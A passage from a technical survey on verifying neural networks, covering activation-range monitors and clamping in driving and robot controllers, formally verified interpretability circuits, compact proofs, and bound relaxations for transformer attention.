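### The Audi highway study

Cheng and colleagues studied Audi's standby driving network. With a sound envelope, which has to allow for every possible image, verification always produced counterexamples unlike anything a car would encounter, such as images without texture. They therefore fitted the envelope to images from one section of the German A9 highway, recorded in different weather and from different lanes. The late layers contained only ReLUs and batch normalisation, so the researchers could verify those layers exactly with a mixed-integer linear program.

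They proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road. They suspected that the proof failed because of the network itself, but they don't report an image on which it makes this mistake.

Recording only each neuron's smallest and largest value was often not enough for a proof. Suppose two neighbouring neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ both range from 0 to 1, but never differ by more than 0.1 on the training images. If the margin is $0.5 - n_1 + n_2$, its minimum over these ranges is $-0.5$, at $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 0$. Adding the bound on the difference raises the minimum to 0.4. In some cases the team also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of neighbouring neurons. The monitor has to check these differences too, but a graphics processor can compute them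 in parallel.

The study shows that one can prove useful properties this way, but it doesn't report how often the monitor raised an alarm on new drives, so we can't tell whether the alarm rate would have been acceptable on the road.

### Conditions that a classifier has to recognise

The proved property applies only when the road bends to the right. A small classifier, which Cheng and colleagues call an input property characterizer, has to recognise this condition from the activations in the monitored layer. The verifier searches $S$ for an activation vector that makes the characterizer output "yes" and the tail produce a forbidden output. If none exists, the network is safe on every input for which the characterizer outputs "yes" and the monitor raises no alarm.

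A characterizer that wrongly outputs "yes" only gives the verifier more to prove. But if it outputs "no" on a real right-hand bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the safety claim holds with probability $1-\gamma$, provided the network is safe on the images used to train the characterizer. This part of the guarantee remains statistical. The range monitor can't detect these misses, because the activations may still be within range.

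The figure $1-\gamma$ can also make the guarantee look stronger than it is, because $\gamma$ is a share of all images. Suppose 2% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses a quarter of them. Then $\gamma$ is 0.5%, so the claim holds with probability 99.5%, although the proof leaves out one bend in four. The miss rate among bends is more informative, and we can bound it by testing the characterizer on randomly chosen held-out images of bends. An adversary could still look for a bend that the characterizer misses.

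For some conditions, no characterizer worked. A classifier trained to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. The team suggests that the late layers had discarded this information because the network didn't need it to compute a waypoint. Moving to an earlier layer might recover the information, but would leave more of the network to verify.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses separate networks to express conditions, such as a network that recognises stop signs. It recommends training them on different data from the network under verification, to avoid systematic errors. A characterizer that shares the head with the main network is more prone to such errors, since one error in the head can cause both to fail. But a separate network that takes the image as input brings back the problem of verifying from pixels.

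### Monitors that allow for small changes

If a monitor raises too many false alarms, people will ignore it or switch it off. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem with a vehicle on a laboratory race track, where effects such as tiny changes in lighting could cause false alarms. Cheng's solution is to build the envelope from guaranteed ranges instead of single activation vectors. For each training input $v$, the method works as follows:

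1. Compute the activations at a layer $k_p$ before the monitored layer $k$. If $k_p = 0$, these are the input values themselves.
2. Allow each of these values to change by up to $\Delta$.
3. Propagate the resulting box to layer $k$ with a sound method such as interval arithmetic. This gives a range $[l_j(v), u_j(v)]$ for each monitored neuron $j$.

The monitor then accepts every value between

$$L_j = \min_v\, l_j(v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_j = \max_v\, u_j(v).$$

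If a new input's activations at layer $k_p$ are all within $\Delta$ of those of some training input, the monitor cannot raise an alarm. An alarm therefore proves that the input differs from every training input by more than $\Delta$ in at least one value at that layer.

The same idea works for monitors that record only whether each neuron is on (above a threshold $c_j$) or off. The robust version records "on" if $l_j > c_j$, "off" if $u_j \le c_j$, and accepts both otherwise. For example, at the input $(0.3, 0.4)$, the small network has pre-activations $0.7$ and $-0.1$, so with thresholds of zero the pattern is (on, off). If each input can change by up to 0.1, the ranges become $[0.5, 0.9]$ and $[-0.3, 0.1]$, so the monitor accepts both (on, off) and (on, on).

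An input with $m$ undecided neurons adds $2^m$ patterns, but a binary decision diagram, which stores sets of bit strings compactly, can hold them without listing each one. Cheng also describes a finer version that divides each neuron's values into four intervals and accepts every interval that overlaps $[l_j, u_j]$.

On the race track, the robust monitor reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125% and detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, 0.125% still means a false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they raised few warnings when something was wrong.

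Cheng's result establishes only the conditions under which the monitor will not raise an alarm. To show that the network is safe, we still have to verify the tail over the larger envelope. If this succeeds with $k_p = 0$, the containment argument proves the property for every input within $\Delta$ of a training input, even without a monitor. A larger $\Delta$ covers more inputs but makes the tail harder to verify. On-off patterns are less suitable for these proofs because they don't limit how large an active neuron's value can be.

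### Clamping activations to their ranges

Clamping replaces each activation with the nearest value in its range:

$$\bar a_j = \min\big(u_j, \max(l_j, a_j)\big).$$

With clamping, the tail receives only vectors from the box, so a proof over the box covers every input and the system needs no alarm. But the proof applies to the clamped network. When an activation leaves its range, that network produces an output that meets the requirement but may be wrong. In the small network, clamping $a_2$ to $[0, 0.3]$ changes its value at $(0.6, 0.1)$ from 0.5 to 0.3. This satisfies $a_2 < 0.4$, but if $a_2$ is meant to measure a real quantity, the clamp hides a dangerous reading.

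Clamping to a box is easy because the system can clamp each neuron separately. The Audi study used bounds on the differences between neurons' activations, and enforcing those would mean adjusting several neurons together.

Engineers have mostly used clamping against hardware faults. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, describe Ranger, a tool that protects a network from random bit flips during computation. It measures activation ranges on a sample of the training data and clamps the activations to those ranges, along with the outputs of certain layers that follow them, such as pooling layers. In one example, a bit flip changed a steering angle from 156.58 to $-46.47$ degrees, and clamping restored it to 156.91 degrees.

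Clamping activations with Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in six image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two steering networks. It increased computation by only about 0.5%. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that range checks detected more than 99% of the faults that would have corrupted the output, and that the best correction methods reduced the rate of corrupted outputs to 1% or less.

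Clamping at the largest sampled value did not reduce accuracy on new data in any network that Chen and colleagues tested. Tighter limits gave more protection but reduced accuracy. In one steering network, lowering the limit to the 99.9th percentile of the sampled values reduced the share of faults that caused steering errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the network's ordinary root-mean-square error from 6.07 to 8.57. At the 98th percentile, the error was 13.94. Resetting out-of-range values to zero was worse still and gave wrong answers on three of five test images.

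These are test results, and Chen and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs. Verifying the tail over the clamped box would prove that no fault before the clamp, however many bits it flipped, could make the network violate the requirement. A fault after the clamp could still cause a violation.

Clamping doesn't automatically repair a proof that uses sampled ranges as intermediate bounds. Suppose a neuron's sampled range is $[-0.5, 0.5]$, but its pre-activation $z$ can fall to $-0.7$. The upper line is $0.5(z + 0.5)$, which equals $-0.1$ at $z = -0.7$. The ReLU outputs 0 there, with or without the clamp, so the "upper" line is too low. To get a sound proof, the verifier has to treat the clamp as part of the network. It can write it as

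$$l + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - l) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - u)$$

and use sound ranges for the values that enter it. A monitor does repair such a proof for inputs that raise no alarm, but only if it checks every neuron whose range the verifier used.

A related method changes language models' behaviour. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identified a direction $v$ in activation space that separates a model's default assistant behaviour from role-playing. Their method, activation capping, replaces an activation vector $h$ with

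$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $v$ has length 1. This raises the component along $v$ to at least $\tau$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Applied at several layers, it reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' benchmark performance. The cap makes one inequality true at each of those layers, but the activations can still vary in every other direction. Without a proof that the later layers are safe for all those activations, the evidence that capping prevents harmful responses is only empirical.

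The threshold $\tau$ also came from samples. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested the English thresholds for one of these models, Qwen3-32B, in 30 other languages. In all of them, the model's average default activations lay below the English cap. Capping would therefore alter ordinary responses in those languages, and would change activations most in those with the least online training data.

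### What the absence of an alarm means

If a monitor raises no alarm, the proved property holds, but the network's answer may still be wrong. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured how well alarms match errors. For each digit, they recorded the on-off patterns of 40 neurons on correctly classified handwritten examples. They varied how many neurons could differ from a recorded pattern before the monitor raised an alarm. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and the classifier's error rate of 1.19%.

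| Neurons allowed to differ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Misclassified images that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The most tolerant monitor rarely raises an alarm, and almost a third of its alarms correspond to real errors, but it misses five out of six errors. On a traffic-sign classifier, a monitor for stop signs raised an alarm on 32.92% of images when it required an exact match, and on 4.58% when three neurons could differ.

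Boxes have a similar weakness because most of their volume may be far from any training data. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the corners of such boxes, where every neuron is close to one end of its range. A box for 40 neurons has $2^{40}$ corners, or about a trillion, so even a large training set leaves nearly all of them empty. The team sampled points from 1,000 empty corners of a digit classifier's box, and the classifier labelled many of them with high confidence. They also altered real images until the activations moved into a chosen corner. The network classified one altered "1" as a "4", and the monitor raised no alarm.

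*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses separate boxes for each class. An input raises an alarm if its activations lie outside the predicted class's boxes, even if they fall inside another class's box. This makes an adversary's task harder, but each class's boxes still have empty corners.

An adversary who keeps the activations inside the envelope cannot violate the proved property, because the verifier has checked the whole envelope, including the parts that contain no sampled activations. But the property is usually much weaker than correctness. In the Audi study, the proof rules out steering far to the left on a recognised right-hand bend, but not steering straight ahead. An adversary could also try to fool the characterizer, or set off alarms to disrupt the system.

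Cheng, Wu and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by retraining only the tail to give low confidence at points from empty corners. Average confidence there fell to about one in ten, the lowest possible with ten digits, and test accuracy barely changed. The monitor remained valid because the head stayed the same, but any earlier proof about the tail would have to be repeated.

### Responding to an alarm

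An alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes a monitor from run-time assurance, which also needs a mechanism that acts on the monitor's output, for example by switching to a simpler, trusted controller. The response also has to come in time. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that if a car's monitor takes too long to detect an error, even full braking may not prevent a collision. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but lengthen this delay.

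Some alarms come from harmless conditions that were missing from the training data, and engineers may then want to enlarge the envelope. This normally means verifying the tail again. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes cases where the old proof can still be used. In its example, the old proof holds for any value of one neuron from 0 to 12. After the input set grows, the value reaches only 6.2, so the rest of the proof still applies.

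Designers can also build a network whose activations can never leave their ranges. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's controller into two parts. A large model processes images and instructions and passes a short vector to a small network, which also receives readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. A tanh function keeps every number in the vector between $-1$ and $1$. The verifier checks the small network for every vector in this range, so the result doesn't depend on how the large model interprets the scene. The requirements refer to sensor readings, such as the distance to an obstacle, so the method doesn't need a characterizer.

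In the simulated tasks, the verifier certified the small network as safe for between 78.9% and 99.4% of its possible inputs. For the rest, a fallback called a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, and the robots had no safety violations in the simulated tests. But in one navigation task, the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. In 18 runs with a physical robot, the shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8% to zero, and the success rate was 61.1% with or without it.

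The tanh makes the activation ranges certain, but the proof about the small network is still statistical. Corsi and colleagues used a verifier that estimates safe regions from random points. In simulation, they set it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume was unsafe. The shield doesn't check actions in the certified region, so an unsafe action there would go through. A sound verifier could fix this, and might be practical for a network with only two layers of 32 neurons.

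## Can a claim about a network's internal circuit be verified under patched activations?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activations to work out which algorithm it has learned. They change hidden activations to find out which parts of the network produce a behaviour. They usually test only a few replacement values, but a verifier can check a continuous set of them.

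### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, that supposedly produces some behaviour on its own. To test a circuit, researchers run the network on an input and patch, or replace, the activations of all components outside the circuit. If the output hardly changes, they call the circuit faithful.

The result depends on the values that replace the original activations. Zero patching uses zeros, and mean patching uses each component's average activation over a sample. Other schemes copy activations from a different input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also describes using a constant learned by gradient descent to keep the network's loss low.

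A circuit can pass one of these tests by luck. In the small network from earlier sections, the margin is $1.5 - a_1 + 2a_2$. Suppose someone claims that $a_1$ alone is the circuit. At the input $(0.3, 0.4)$, $a_2$ is already 0, so zero patching doesn't change the margin and the circuit passes the test. But $a_2$ reaches 0.5 on other inputs in $C$, and patching in that value raises the margin from 0.8 to 1.8.

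### Faithfulness over a continuous set

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two kinds of faithfulness that a verifier can prove. Let $A$ be the circuit, and let $f_A(x \mid v)$ be the output on input $x$ when the components outside $A$ have the activations $v$. The circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed patch $v_0$ and a tolerance $\delta$,

$$|f_A(x \mid v_0) - f(x)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } x \in C.$$

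Patching robustness instead fixes the input and varies the patch. Let $h_{\bar A}(z)$ be the activations outside the circuit when the full network runs on $z$, and let $P$ be the set of inputs that may supply patches. The circuit is patching-robust if, for every reference input $x_j$ in a given list,

$$|f_A(x_j \mid h_{\bar A}(z)) - f(x_j)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in P.$$

When patches can come from anywhere in $C$, the difference for the circuit $a_1$ at $(0.3, 0.4)$ is $2a_2$. This can reach 1, so the circuit is patching-robust only for tolerances of at least 1.

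### One copy supplies the patches for another

Verifiers normally take one network and one input set, so Hadad and colleagues combine copies of the network into a larger one. To check input robustness, they give the same input to the full network and to a copy with the fixed patch, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs.

The check for patching robustness runs the first copy on a free input $z$ in $P$ and the second on the reference input $x_j$. Each component outside the circuit in the second copy takes its activation from the same component in the first. The verifier then bounds the distance between the second copy's output and $f(x_j)$, which is a known number. Checking both kinds of robustness together takes three copies: one supplies the patches, one computes the correct output and one runs the circuit.

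With this encoding, the hidden perturbation set is the reachable set, $h_{\bar A}(P)$, so we don't have to estimate an activation range, fit an envelope or choose a margin. All the patched activations come from the same $z$, so they keep their relationships, and every genuine counterexample comes with an input that produces it. For instance, if we patch both neurons of the small network at $(0.3, 0.4)$ with activations that inputs in $C$ produce, the margin changes by at most 1.0. If the patched activations could be anywhere in the box $[0.1, 1.3] \times [0, 0.5]$, the margin could change by 1.6.

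The verifier, α,β-CROWN, still uses intermediate bounds for both copies, but it computes them soundly. The disadvantage is that the problem is larger. Cutting a network at a hidden layer normally removes the head from the problem, but this encoding keeps the head and adds a second copy of the network.

### When a larger circuit stays faithful

The basic search starts with the whole network and works from the last layer to the first. It removes a component whenever the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still faithful. The final circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

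Monotonicity can fail when components cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three neurons that all equal $x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and the output $v_1 - v_2 + v_3 = x$. They use it to show that the search can miss a smaller faithful circuit under zero patching. The same happens when the patches come from another input $z$. The circuit containing only $v_3$ outputs $z - z + x = x$, which is correct. Adding $v_2$ to the circuit changes the output to $z - x + x = z$, which can be wrong by 1. With a tolerance below 1, the search cannot remove any single neuron from the full network, so it never finds the one-neuron circuit.

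They prove that monotonicity holds for the two kinds of robustness together if the set $P$ contains $C$ and the reachable activations are closed under recombination. Closure under recombination means that if one input in $P$ produces certain activations in some components, and another input produces certain activations in other components, then a single input in $P$ produces all of them together.

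This is because once a component joins the circuit, its activation no longer comes from the patch. If some input in $P$ produces this new activation together with the remaining patches, the smaller circuit has already passed the test with those values, so the larger circuit cannot produce any output that the smaller one didn't.

Closure is very hard to satisfy. In the small network, $a_1 = 1.3$ and $a_2 = 0.5$ both occur, but never together. Closure across layers is harder still, because the first layer's activations determine the second's, so no input can combine one input's first-layer activations with a different second-layer activation from another. Taken literally, the condition holds in a deep network only if every layer after the first is constant over $P$. In the experiments that combine both kinds of robustness, $P$ is slightly larger than $C$, but Hadad and colleagues don't report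 checking closure.

The strongest claims about circuit size need closure, although the proofs of robustness don't. One algorithm looks for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network, then finds the smallest set that includes at least one component from each. Under monotonicity, no faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. In the three-neuron example, removing any one neuron breaks the network, so the method gives a lower bound of three, even though one neuron is enough. Some circuits for a digit classifier matched their lower bound, but without closure this doesn't prove they were the smallest possible.

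A box envelope would satisfy closure within one layer, because the box contains every combination of values within its ranges. The box must also contain every value that inputs in $C$ produce, so a sampled range could be too narrow. With several layers, the ranges must also allow for mixed activations. Suppose a second-layer neuron in the three-neuron example computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 - v_2)$. Its exact range is $[0,0]$, but patching $v_1$ alone can raise its value to 1. Interval propagation gives the range $[0,1]$, and in general it gives ranges wide enough to preserve monotonicity.

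But the box includes combinations that no single input produces, which makes larger circuits necessary. In the three-neuron example, $v_1$ and $v_2$ could vary independently, so $v_3$ alone would fail and only the whole network would pass. Interval ranges also grow looser with depth. However, the verifier could treat the patches as free inputs, without needing a copy of the network to supply them. The guarantee would also cover patches that take each component's activation from a different input. Using the box might be worthwhile for patches in one or two layers, but probably not for a whole deep network.

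### Results on four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and on a network that guides a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). They searched for at least 100 circuits per network, each based on three test images. For the classifiers, the three images came from the same class.

The first table compares circuits that the search checked only on the images themselves with circuits that it verified for input robustness. Both use zero patching.

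| Network | Checked on images: average size | Checked on images: robust | Verified: average size | Verified: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The second table gives the results for patching robustness.

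| Network | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Verified: average size | Verified: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The searches without verification took less than a second on average. (The MNIST count includes the ten outputs. The paper gives 31 neurons in one place, but its layer sizes add up to 34.)

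"Robust" here is the percentage of circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole neighbourhood. A circuit fails if a single perturbation exceeds the tolerance, so the figure doesn't measure how often or how badly a circuit fails. All the verified circuits are robust by construction, because the search uses the same test as the evaluation. The useful findings are that ordinary circuits often fail this test and that circuits that pass are usually not much larger.

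The percentages leave out cases where evaluating an ordinary circuit timed out. For patching on CIFAR-10, this removed 31% of cases, so the actual figure for zero patching could be from 32% to 63%.

Whether a circuit counts as robust also depends on how its output is measured. For the classifiers, the main tests compare only the score of the correct class, so the predicted class may still change. In the input-robustness test on MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust. When they required all ten scores to stay within 4.0 of the originals, only 6% were robust, and the verified circuits needed 28 of the 34 neurons.

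A more basic limitation is that the patches come from a small neighbourhood of the same image. As this neighbourhood shrinks, the patches approach the image's own activations, and eventually even an empty circuit passes. In the small network, if $P$ contains the inputs within 0.05 of $(0.3, 0.4)$, patching both neurons changes the margin by at most 0.1, so an empty circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.1 even though the output depends on $a_1$.

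The MNIST results show the same effect. As the patching radius rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons, while the share of mean-patched circuits that passed fell from 93% to 1.2%. At small radii, zero patching can change activations much more than any patch in the neighbourhood, which probably explains why the verified MNIST circuits in the second table are smaller than the zero-patched ones. Interpretability researchers often take patches from a substantially different input. Covering such patches would require a much larger $P$, which would loosen the verifier's bounds.

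These networks are also very small. The search needs at least one verification query per component, and every query involves at least two copies of the network. On CIFAR-10, the search took an hour and a half to remove about six of 72 filters, which hardly simplifies the network. The experiments show that verified circuit discovery works but provide little evidence that it would give a useful explanation of a large model.

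### Exact claims about narrower circuits

A verifier has less to do if the patch is fixed and the inputs form a finite list. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verifies language-model circuits under zero patching and allows continuous perturbations only at the last hidden layer. From there, the score of each candidate token $t$ is linear in the activations, with weights $u_t$. If the chosen token $y$ leads token $t$ by $m_t$, the exact safe radius is

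$$\min_{t \ne y} \frac{m_t}{\|u_y - u_t\|_1}.$$

In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani verified a circuit with three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The result covers 1,280 listed prompts, each with a radius of at least 0.015. To do this, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced attention heads with short programs, so the proof is about the rebuilt model. Before the heads were replaced, the model still made 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correctly with the two selected heads set to zero. A circuit can therefore be faithful even when the model has another way to produce the same answers.

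Circuits can also change with the examples that researchers use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply randomized smoothing to the list of examples. They repeatedly delete each example with probability $p$, rerun the search, and keep the components that appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. With high confidence, these components stay in the circuit after any

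$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions. With $p = \tau = 0.9$, this covers four changes. The guarantee is about the stability of the search, and a stable circuit may still be unfaithful.

### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs. The models receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. They do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to.

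Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. One shorter proof uses the models' structure to show that if a model is correct on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on the original sequence of four. Checking these simpler cases takes about $2^{25}$ operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, while the true average is 99.9%. Proofs that use more of the explanation take only about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guarantees 70.2%.

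The proofs set the parts that the explanation leaves out to the values that reduce performance most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Zero patching tests one replacement, while the two-copy encoding covers every replacement that a neighbourhood of inputs can produce. Compact proofs allow for the worst case over all inputs, often with simplifications that make the assumed case even worse.

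These simplifications lose precision for the same reason as interval propagation. Suppose we want the minimum of $y + (z/10 - y)$, where $y$ and $z$ lie between 0 and 10. Minimising the two terms separately gives $-10$, because it uses $y = 0$ in the first and $y = 10$ in the second. The true minimum is 0. Separate minimisation gives the correct answer if we first move the second term's average over $z$, $0.5 - y$, into the first term. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee falls to 34.9%.

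Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require their verifier to return a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. They studied networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had proposed two competing explanations of these networks, but neither produced a useful bound. The explanation from Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and verification with it took a third as long as checking every input.

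*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly proves formally how a ReLU layer performs modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends judging explanations by compact proofs, since a proof's bound reflects the explanation's accuracy and its length reflects the explanation's simplicity.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound on their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, but this would no longer give a strict guarantee.

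*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) encounters the same problem when it automates the proofs. It uses a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. If layer $l$ is $K_l$-Lipschitz and the reconstruction adds a new error $e_l$, the total error satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l.$$

If every $K_l$ is 2, ten layers multiply the first error by 1,024. The resulting bounds are informative for a single fully connected layer but not for the whole model.

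## How far do these methods reach on transformers and language models?

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Each block adds to this vector the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feedforward network. We can cut the network between any two blocks, because every path from input to output passes through the tokens' residual streams at that point. Bounding what happens after the cut is much harder than in the networks we have considered so far.

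### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each token's vector. For token $i$, it then computes scores $s_{ij}$, attention weights $p_{ij}$ and an output $o_i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{T}k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\,v_j.$$

A feedforward layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. In attention, a perturbation changes both factors of every product, in the scores $q_i^T k_j$ and in the weighted values $p_{ij}v_j$. The softmax makes each attention weight $p_{ij}$ depend on all the scores for query $i$. Most transformers also normalise each vector by dividing it by its standard deviation, which the perturbation changes too.

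Perturbations also spread between tokens. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, perturbed a single token and found that this affected every position from the second layer on. In a language model that reads from left to right, the perturbation would spread only to later positions.

Loose intermediate bounds have a larger effect in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this on fully connected digit classifiers by using interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds. The output bounds moved by about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

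Memory is another limit. If we perturb 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, about four million numbers change at once. Backward propagation needs a coefficient for each of these numbers for every neuron it bounds, so bounding four million neurons together would take about 67 terabytes. Splitting the work across two graphics cards halved the peak memory in one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, but half of 67 terabytes is still far more than two cards can hold.

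### Relaxing a product

Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. Neither $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ nor $(u_x-x)(u_y-y)$ can be negative. Expanding them gives two planes that lie below the product:

$$xy \ge P_1 = l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge P_2 = u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y.$$

Two similar planes lie above it. Because the planes are linear, the backward recursion can pass through them. The first verifier for transformers, published in 2020, always used $P_1$ as the lower plane.

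Fixing the choice of plane in advance can give a loose lower bound on a product. If $x$ and $y$ both range from $-1$ to $1$, their product is at least $-1$. But the lower-bounding plane $P_1 = -x-y-1$ falls to $-3$ at $(1,1)$, and the other, $P_2 = x+y-1$, falls to $-3$ at $(-1,-1)$. The average of the two planes is $-1$ everywhere, which is the exact minimum of the product.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, therefore use a mixture of the planes. They write the higher of the two as $P_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(P_2 - P_1)$ and replace the ReLU with its usual lower line of slope $\alpha$, which gives

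$$xy \ge (1-\alpha)P_1 + \alpha P_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Gradient ascent can now tune $\alpha$ for each product, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. Huang and colleagues propose the same mixtures and show that all of them have the same average gap to the true product, so tuning changes where the bound is tight but not how tight it is on average. The average gap is $r_x r_y$, where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the half-widths of the two ranges, so doubling both ranges quadruples it.

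Huang and colleagues tested the mixtures on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, perturbing one token's embedding at a time. The table shows the average certified change per coordinate on Yelp reviews.

| Layers | Fixed planes | Tuned mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0275 |
| 2 | 0.0164 | 0.0173 |
| 3 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 |

Tuning increased the radii by 5% to 9%, while going from one layer to three reduced them by more than half. Some of that reduction may occur because the deeper classifiers are different networks that are less robust. With three layers, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds with tuning, compared with up to 21 seconds for fixed planes.

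Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers and found larger gains in the best cases. On six-layer models, tuning the planes gave a radius up to 3.6 times that from fixed planes. On film reviews, tuning raised the average time to find the radius from 11 to 974 seconds. A simpler rule that picks one of the two planes for each product took 13 seconds and gave radii up to 1.8 times those from fixed planes.

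Typical gains can be much smaller. In a separate test on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, tuning the planes improved the margin bound by 0.5% on average. A tighter softmax relaxation improved it by 1.2%, and the two together improved it by 1.6%.

### Softmax and normalisation

Bounding each attention weight separately ignores that the weights sum to one. Suppose a token attends to three others, whose values are 0, 1 and 3, and each score can be anywhere from $-1$ to $1$. Each weight is then at least 0.063, so separate bounds give a weighted average of at least $0.063 \cdot (1+3) \approx 0.25$. The true minimum is 0.43, because the first weight cannot exceed 0.79 and the other two must make up the rest.

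Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute this minimum exactly. If all the scores but one are fixed, the weighted average only rises or only falls as that score increases, so the minimum is at a corner of the box of scores. They also prove that, after sorting the values, it's enough to check the corners that give the highest allowed scores to the $m$ smallest values and the lowest allowed scores to the rest. With $K$ tokens, $m$ ranges from 0 to $K$, which leaves $K+1$ corners to check instead of $2^K$.

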